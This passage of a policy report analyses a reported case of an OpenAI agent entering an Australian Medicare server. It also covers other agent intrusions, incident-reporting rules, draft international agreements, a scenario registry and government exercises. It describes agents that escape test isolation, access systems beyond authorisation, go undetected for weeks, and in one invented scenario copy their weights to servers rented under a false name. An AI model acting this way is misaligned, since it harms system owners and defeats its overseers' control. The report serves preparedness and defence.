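Of the five measures in the Venice statement, incident reporting would have helped most. If OpenAI had faced a deadline of 72 hours after discovery, like the one in New York's law, Australia would have heard by about 15 August. With a 15-day deadline like California's, it would have heard by 27 August. But even a report on 12 August, the day OpenAI discovered the incident, would have shortened the 83-day delay by only 29 days, because a reporting deadline can't start until the developer notices the incident.

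A tripwire might have shortened the initial 54-day period. Unauthorised access to an outside computer is a clear trigger, and a rule could require the developer to stop the run and contact the system's owner. This would have worked only if OpenAI had been monitoring its training runs closely enough to see the access as it happened. In practice, the Hugging Face intrusion served as a tripwire, but only by accident and a month late.

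Disclosure before the breach could have helped. If OpenAI had been required to tell an authority that it was training agents without the usual safeguards and letting them reach live websites, officials could have asked for better isolation or monitoring. Registering the model would have added little. The entry would probably have been in an American register, and Services Australia would not have learned from it that an agent had been inside its portal.

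An Australian contingency plan for AI incidents could have saved most of the final nine days. Under such a plan, Services Australia's staff would have had to call the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator as soon as they read that an AI model had got into a government server. Without that requirement, they handled the email as a report of a software vulnerability, which is how OpenAI had described it.

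OpenAI signed the Paris Call in November, but Australia was not among the first signatories. Australian ministers would have been able to cite the Call's support for timely warnings, but OpenAI could have replied that a notice sent after a full investigation was timely.

A duty officer in each country would have shortened the warning's route. OpenAI could have telephoned the American officer in August, who could have called an Australian counterpart within the hour. The American officer would have made no difference, though, unless OpenAI had chosen to call or the law had required it to. The two governments already had ways to exchange a secret warning, because both belong to the Five Eyes alliance and the network of AI safety institutes. Yet Australia's institute found out nine days after Services Australia received the email. An Australian officer would have helped even without an American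 one, if OpenAI had had the number.

### Other incidents and the research exemption

The Medicare breach was one of many incidents involving AI agents. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Anthropic has also disclosed cases of agents leaving their test environments and hacking other systems. The Australian review cites both companies' disclosures as a reason to expect more incidents.

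The Hugging Face agent had to break out of isolation, while the Medicare agent seems to have had web access for its research task and then went further than OpenAI had authorised. Stronger isolation during testing would help prevent the first kind of incident but not the second.

Outsiders have found some of this activity. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, linked swarms of agents to OpenAI. The agents had probed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and two American websites in May and June. OpenAI told The Record that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. Governments could fund similar monitoring.

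The strongest legal response may come from the EU. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

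Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. On a plain reading, this exclusion covers an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally. However, it does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", and a Medicare server is a real-world system. The companies can answer that the Act uses this phrase for planned trials of a product, not for an agent that accesses systems nobody directed it to.

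The Commission may have a better argument in the duty to notify it of large models, which can begin during training. That duty would make little sense if the law did not apply at all before release, but it does not prove that the duty to report serious incidents starts equally early. Another difficulty is that the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions both happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, the Act would not cover the stage at which both intrusions occurred.

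### How much a small incident can show

The direct harm was slight, which probably explains some of the delay. If hospitals had been losing patient records, officials would have had journalists calling them and would have moved faster. The nine days inside the Australian government are therefore a poor guide to how it would behave in a disaster. A larger emergency would also bring new difficulties, such as many agencies needing the same few experts at once.

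The incident also did not test whether two governments could contain a model together. OpenAI's email reported no sign that the agent had kept access, so nobody had to shut down a server abroad or decide whether to cut off a service that people relied on. The company was willing to apologise and appear before parliament, and the two countries are close allies. A warning between rival countries, or from a developer that expected to be prosecuted, might have taken longer or never come.

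The failure to notice the breach is more likely to recur in a serious case. OpenAI missed it for about 54 days because the agent did nothing that forced anyone to look. An agent that quietly copied weights or stole research on a pathogen could go unnoticed in the same way, even if the eventual harm were much greater. The known cases may also make detection look more reliable than it is, since they include only those that a developer or an outsider eventually found.

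## Agreements and response plans drafted before a crisis

Australian ministers announced plans for an AI safety regulator less than seven weeks after the prime minister revealed the Medicare breach. In a March 2026 report for Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments may accept binding international AI agreements only after a far worse crisis, and should have the texts and institutions ready before it happens.

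### Why agreement might need a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments have enough foresight but lack reasons to act together. In their view, the US sees no need for international limits on companies it could regulate at home, China will not let outsiders inspect its models, and smaller powers care more about getting access to AI than about restricting it. Regulators also have far less money than the companies they oversee. The paper cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital in 2026, while the EU set aside €1 billion to enforce its AI Act. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that another summit or a better set of principles would change any of this.

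A crisis might make an international agreement possible, because governments have more to lose by doing nothing and those who would normally block a deal are weaker. The opportunity is short, since attention soon moves on and opponents regroup.

Events since March 2026 only partly fit this argument. In September the US and China agreed to set up an incident channel, and in November nine states signed the Paris Call, although no catastrophe had occurred. But neither arrangement is binding, and both followed a summer in which companies disclosed several break-ins by AI agents.

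### What makes a reform last

Wilkinson and colleagues think four conditions determine whether a crisis leads to lasting reform. People must see the event as a shared threat rather than one organisation's mistake. Someone must have the authority to act quickly, and others must accept it. Officials must already have laws, forums or procedures for turning decisions into action. Enough of the main players must still want the reform once the emergency is over. The table applies these conditions to the report's three cases.

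| Condition | Financial crisis, 2007–08 | WannaCry, 2017 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threat | Banks failed in all the major economies at once, and experts understood how losses spread | The attack hit victims at random through a known software flaw | Governments disputed where the virus came from and blamed one another |
| Accepted authority | Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers | Britain's new cyber agency had the technical credibility to coordinate | WHO could not enforce its advice, and expertise became political |
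| Existing channels | The G20 and a forum of financial regulators were available | Informal contacts worked, but no international body had jurisdiction | WHO had procedures, but countries went their own way |
| Lasting incentives | Every large economy had suffered | Companies and hospitals all wanted protection | Countries competed for vaccines |
| Result | Stricter bank rules and a stronger international watchdog | Reforms in Britain, little abroad | Little lasting international machinery, in the researchers' view |

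One reform after the financial crisis works much like an AI tripwire. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, scores the world's largest banks on how much damage their failure would do. A bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. However, poorer countries had little say in the new rules, even though the crisis had hurt them too. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that countries unprepared for an AI crisis could likewise have rules imposed on them.

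WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, and it disrupted many British hospitals. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with clarifying what states must not do in cyberspace. But they note that UN experts had already developed the relevant norms by 2015, so WannaCry at most reinforced them.

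This verdict on COVID-19 is a little harsh. WHO's members did amend the health regulations and adopt the Pandemic Agreement, although they have not yet finished its most difficult part. Poor conditions may therefore slow reform without preventing it.

Three cases cannot show that all four conditions are necessary. The researchers chose the cases because the responses differed, and they already knew how each had ended. The conditions are still plausible, and the nuclear conventions that followed Chernobyl fit them well.

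Wilkinson and colleagues expect the best results from a crisis that harms all the major powers equally, has a clear cause and falls in a field where people trust the experts. If they are right, the prospects for AI are discouraging. The simultaneous failure of AI systems in the world's banks might meet these conditions, but an escaped model would look more like COVID-19. It would probably come from one company in one country, and investigators might need months to establish whether anyone had directed it. Rival governments could blame each other in the meantime, and they might not agree on a treaty.

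### Agreements kept in a drawer

An "off-the-shelf" agreement is one that negotiators draft before there is enough political support to adopt it. Wilkinson and colleagues take their example from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which governments phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers replaced many of those chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. From 2009, a few island states and the North American governments proposed amending the treaty to cut HFCs as well. Several large developing countries resisted for years. When they dropped their opposition, an American-led draft was already available, and the parties adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. Informal talks had helped because they let delegates test ideas without committing their governments.

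Wilkinson and colleagues set three requirements for an agreement drafted before a crisis. States must settle its core in advance, including the main obligations and technical vocabulary. The rest should come in modules that states can adapt to the crisis. Those who carry out the agreement should be able to use existing means of enforcement. The Kigali amendment to the Montreal Protocol met all three requirements. Every party accepted cuts in HFCs, but rich countries had to start in 2019, most developing countries agreed to freeze their use in 2024, and India and some others got until 2028. The Protocol already had a reporting system and a fund for poorer countries.

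An AI agreement structured this way might have as its core a duty to warn and a list of contact points. Separate modules could set terms for visiting experts, pause certain kinds of training, or allow a state to ask another to shut down servers. After the theft of a model, governments could adopt the module on servers and leave the one on training for later.

The HFC example shows the value of having a draft, but no sudden disaster preceded the Kigali meeting, so it does not support the claim that agreement requires a crisis. The negotiators were also amending a treaty that countries had been implementing for nearly 30 years, and AI has no such treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest starting with organisations that can act under their existing mandates. The Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and the UN's technology office could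 write procedures for cross-border incidents.

They would also let negotiators postpone the hardest questions, such as enforcement and who pays. That makes drafting easier but may leave the most important parts unfinished. Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement took the same risk when they postponed its annex on sharing vaccines.

### A registry of if-then plans

A treaty text does not show what each company or agency would actually do at two in the morning. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to collect that information. It would work as follows:

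1. An independent technical panel with rotating members writes a library of scenarios and the harms each could cause.
2. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans for these scenarios. Each filer states the threshold at which it will act, what it will do, and the resources it has committed.
3. A public authority compares the plans, which all have the same format and a time stamp. It looks for gaps and overlaps and suggests improvements.
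4. The participants practise their plans in exercises. The panel then uses the results, along with lessons from real incidents, to update the library.

The scenarios could be widely available, while only the authority and the participants concerned would see the plans.

In this invented set of filings, an unreleased model has copied its weights to servers it rented under a false name in another country.

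| Filer | If | Then | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Monitoring shows weights leaving the company's network without authorisation | Stop the model within 15 minutes. Telephone the cloud company and the home authority within an hour | Two engineers on call at all times |
| Cloud company | A court or authority in the host country orders a shutdown | Suspend the account within 30 minutes and keep the logs | A desk staffed around the clock |
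| Authority in the developer's country | A developer reports an escaped model | Check the report and warn the host country within an hour | One duty officer |

Each plan is reasonable, but together they would fail because the developer expects the cloud company to act on a telephone call. The cloud company would wait for an order from the host country, where nobody has filed a plan to issue one. The registry's staff could find this gap by listing what has to happen before each action and checking whether anyone has promised to do it. The host country could then appoint an official who can give the order at night, or the cloud company could agree to suspend suspicious accounts for a day at a developer's request.

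Mengesha proposes rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing power. Companies that file plans might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act once their own threshold was met. However, a bond would give them a reason to keep their thresholds vague, and they would usually hold the evidence of when a threshold was crossed.

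Mengesha also recognises that organisations might file impressive plans they cannot carry out or treat filing as a substitute for preparing, and that companies or officials might gain influence over the panel and steer it towards scenarios that suit them. But a basic registry needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises, so two friendly countries could try one without waiting for a treaty.

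### Planning for capabilities

A registry records what organisations intend to do, which may be less than an emergency requires. Mengesha and colleagues designed their August 2026 pilot to identify the capabilities a government would need.

The researchers began with four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each, they chose three yes-or-no features and looked for a scenario to match every combination. For loss of control, the features were whether few or many actors had the AI, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the system had been improving itself. This method is meant to stop planners from choosing only the scenarios they already have in mind. Eight combinations for each of four threats would make 32 scenarios, but the researchers give the size of their library as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

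They then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. For every scenario, a rater asks whether the capability would be needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. With 28 scenarios, one rater would have to make 1,820 sets of judgements to assess every capability. The team had time to assess only 13, a fifth of the total.

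Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of those 13, partly because the steps depend on one another. Four of the 13 were forms of containment, aimed at computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. An escaped model could survive through any of these that a government failed to cover. Existing institutions also helped less than in other emergencies. The estimated gap between what a crisis demanded and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control, compared with 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks.

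The rating rules also raise the number. A capability counts as necessary if other necessary measures depend on it, so every capability in a chain of dependencies counts, and splitting one into two would add another. The researchers are also cautious about the results because they had very few raters, had to guess how well a government would do things no government has ever tried, and used scenarios that fit very rapid AI progress better than slow progress.

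The researchers ranked the capabilities under several strategies, such as avoiding harmful side effects or insuring against only the worst cases. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most of them. This result is tentative, but if larger studies confirm it, a government could start on both capabilities before deciding how likely a disaster is. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking its contacts with AI companies and allied regulators, neither of which costs much. Allies could also exchange scenario libraries without revealing secrets, because the scenarios come from published sources.

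### What national plans would add

In a 2025 RAND study, Somani and colleagues propose that governments and developers agree on how to define and detect a loss of control over AI. Governments would also track large computing resources and consider requiring incident reports. Developers would write escalation procedures, train staff to use them, and prepare containment measures that work quickly.

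The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, put more weight on legal powers in a September 2025 report. According to Nathan Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the Centre found that the British government lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis. It proposed that ministers be able to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to a model. Companies would also take part in regular national readiness tests. TIME reported that the Centre had in mind disasters such as a terrorist attack or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

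The Centre hoped to see these powers in a British AI bill, but the government has not introduced one. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's legislative plans, did not mention further AI regulation. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), an MP described another route, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government shut down data centres as a last resort.

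A third set of ideas comes from a private meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries, held in London in December 2025 as part of the annual Athens Roundtable conference. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises proposals that won notable support, though not consensus. Participants thought many organisations had written response plans but had not trained their staff or tested their contacts. One proposal would require major developers and deployers to show, before releasing a high-risk system, that they can respond to an incident. Another would give governments emergency powers with explicit activation thresholds, named leaders and the necessary resources.

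These plans would mostly strengthen a government's powers within its own borders. A British minister could order a data centre in Britain to shut down, but would still need the Singaporean government's help to shut down a copy of the AI model in Singapore. National powers and a pre-drafted agreement therefore depend on each other, because a request for help is useless if the state receiving it has no power to act.

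### What officials did in exercises

Crisis exercises give some idea of how officials would behave without such preparation. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions held separately in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-backed developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so the ministers could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

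The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They could not assess FlowGPT themselves and had to rely on its developer, which had an interest in playing down the danger. Acting against the company would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong firm. The officials wanted to cooperate with other countries, but found that negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. This supports drafting agreements early, although each session involved officials from only one country, so none tested real negotiations.

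At an Asia-Pacific exercise in Dalian, China, in 2026, the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC) asked participants to manage a simulated cross-border crisis, an AI-related disruption to regional shipping and trade. In each of three rounds, participants separately recorded how worried they were, how much economic damage they expected and how well they understood the cause. Worry and expected damage rose sharply from the second round, before anyone had a complete diagnosis. Governments would therefore need procedures for acting on uncertain warnings.

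*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a US exercise wanted fast technical analysis, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before a crisis. CISA, the US cyber agency, has run two exercises on AI security incidents with companies and foreign participants and planned to use the lessons in a playbook, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

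Exercises are weak evidence about how often or how badly governments would fail, because the organisers decide what goes wrong. They are better at revealing practical gaps, such as a missing threshold or an unknown phone number.

### Bad rules and abused powers

A text prepared in advance can also be bad. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. Officials had wanted some of its surveillance powers for years but lacked the votes until the attacks. The government later used the law to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans, until a court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorise this. Companies or security agencies could likewise draft AI laws that mainly serve their own interests and wait for a crisis to propose them.

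Wilkinson and colleagues concede that crises have not reliably produced good rules, so they propose drafting the rules before a crisis, when critics have time to object. This works only if the drafts are public, or at least available to legislators and outside experts. An expiry date would also help, because governments would have to defend an emergency rule again once the fear had passed.

Emergency powers can be abused even when the law behind them is sound. In January 2011, the Egyptian government cut off almost all of the country's internet access during mass protests. A government with the power to restrict AI models might use it against a chatbot that helps its critics. Even an honest government could do damage by shutting down a data centre that runs a dangerous model, since the same data centre may also hold hospital records and process bank payments.

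The automatic triggers that Wilkinson and colleagues propose would make it harder for a minister to invent an emergency, but someone would still have to judge whether an event meets them. An order that covers only a particular model or account and lapses after a few days unless a court extends it would be safer than a general power over data centres. A registry like Mengesha's could also help, because a court could compare what ministers did with the plan their government had filed beforehand.

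### Preparing for the wrong crisis

Plans often fail to anticipate the event that happens, as Britain's influenza plans failed to anticipate COVID-19. In the mid-2000s, the US government based its emergency planning on 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these scenarios continued to shape the official list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. An independent researcher stopped the WannaCry ransomware from spreading by buying an internet domain name, which was not in anybody's plan.

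This is a good argument against long, detailed scripts, but a weaker one against general preparations such as contact lists, shutdown powers and technical teams, which are useful in many emergencies. Modular agreements and regularly updated scenarios also reduce the risk, although officials may still trust a plan more than they should.

### The danger of waiting

The most serious objection to waiting for a crisis before drafting agreements is that the world might not recover from the first one. Waiting makes sense only if that crisis is large enough to change governments' minds but small enough to recover from, and nobody can choose its size. Gruetzemacher distinguishes response, which means containing a system and neutralising the threat, from resilience, which comes from infrastructure and institutions built beforehand. If nobody can regain control of a system, governments can rely only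 on resilience.

Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best". They would prefer an agreement without a crisis and do not advise governments to wait. Still, politicians who accept that binding rules are impossible for now may stop trying to negotiate them. Mengesha rejects waiting outright and argues that an imperfect arrangement made soon is better than a perfect one made later.

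The experts at the London meeting disagreed about whether companies should plan for plausible incidents before releasing a system. Some wanted this because certain harms are irreversible and spread quickly. Others preferred to build up the response gradually from evidence of real incidents, since early requirements can be speculative and politicians may struggle to defend them. The gradual approach is reasonable for frequent, limited failures, but it offers little protection against a rare disaster that isn't preceded by smaller incidents.

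Countries can build some protection without waiting for a crisis or a treaty. Jackson argues that resilience and risk management should be core elements of a country's AI strategy. Hospitals, banks and software companies can strengthen their defences now.

WannaCry shows both the promise and the difficulty of this approach. Two months before the attack, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that WannaCry exploited, and it protected any computer that had it, whoever the attackers were. Many organisations, including parts of Britain's health service, had not installed it. An AI agent that can find and exploit a new flaw by itself may leave organisations much less than two months to protect themselves.
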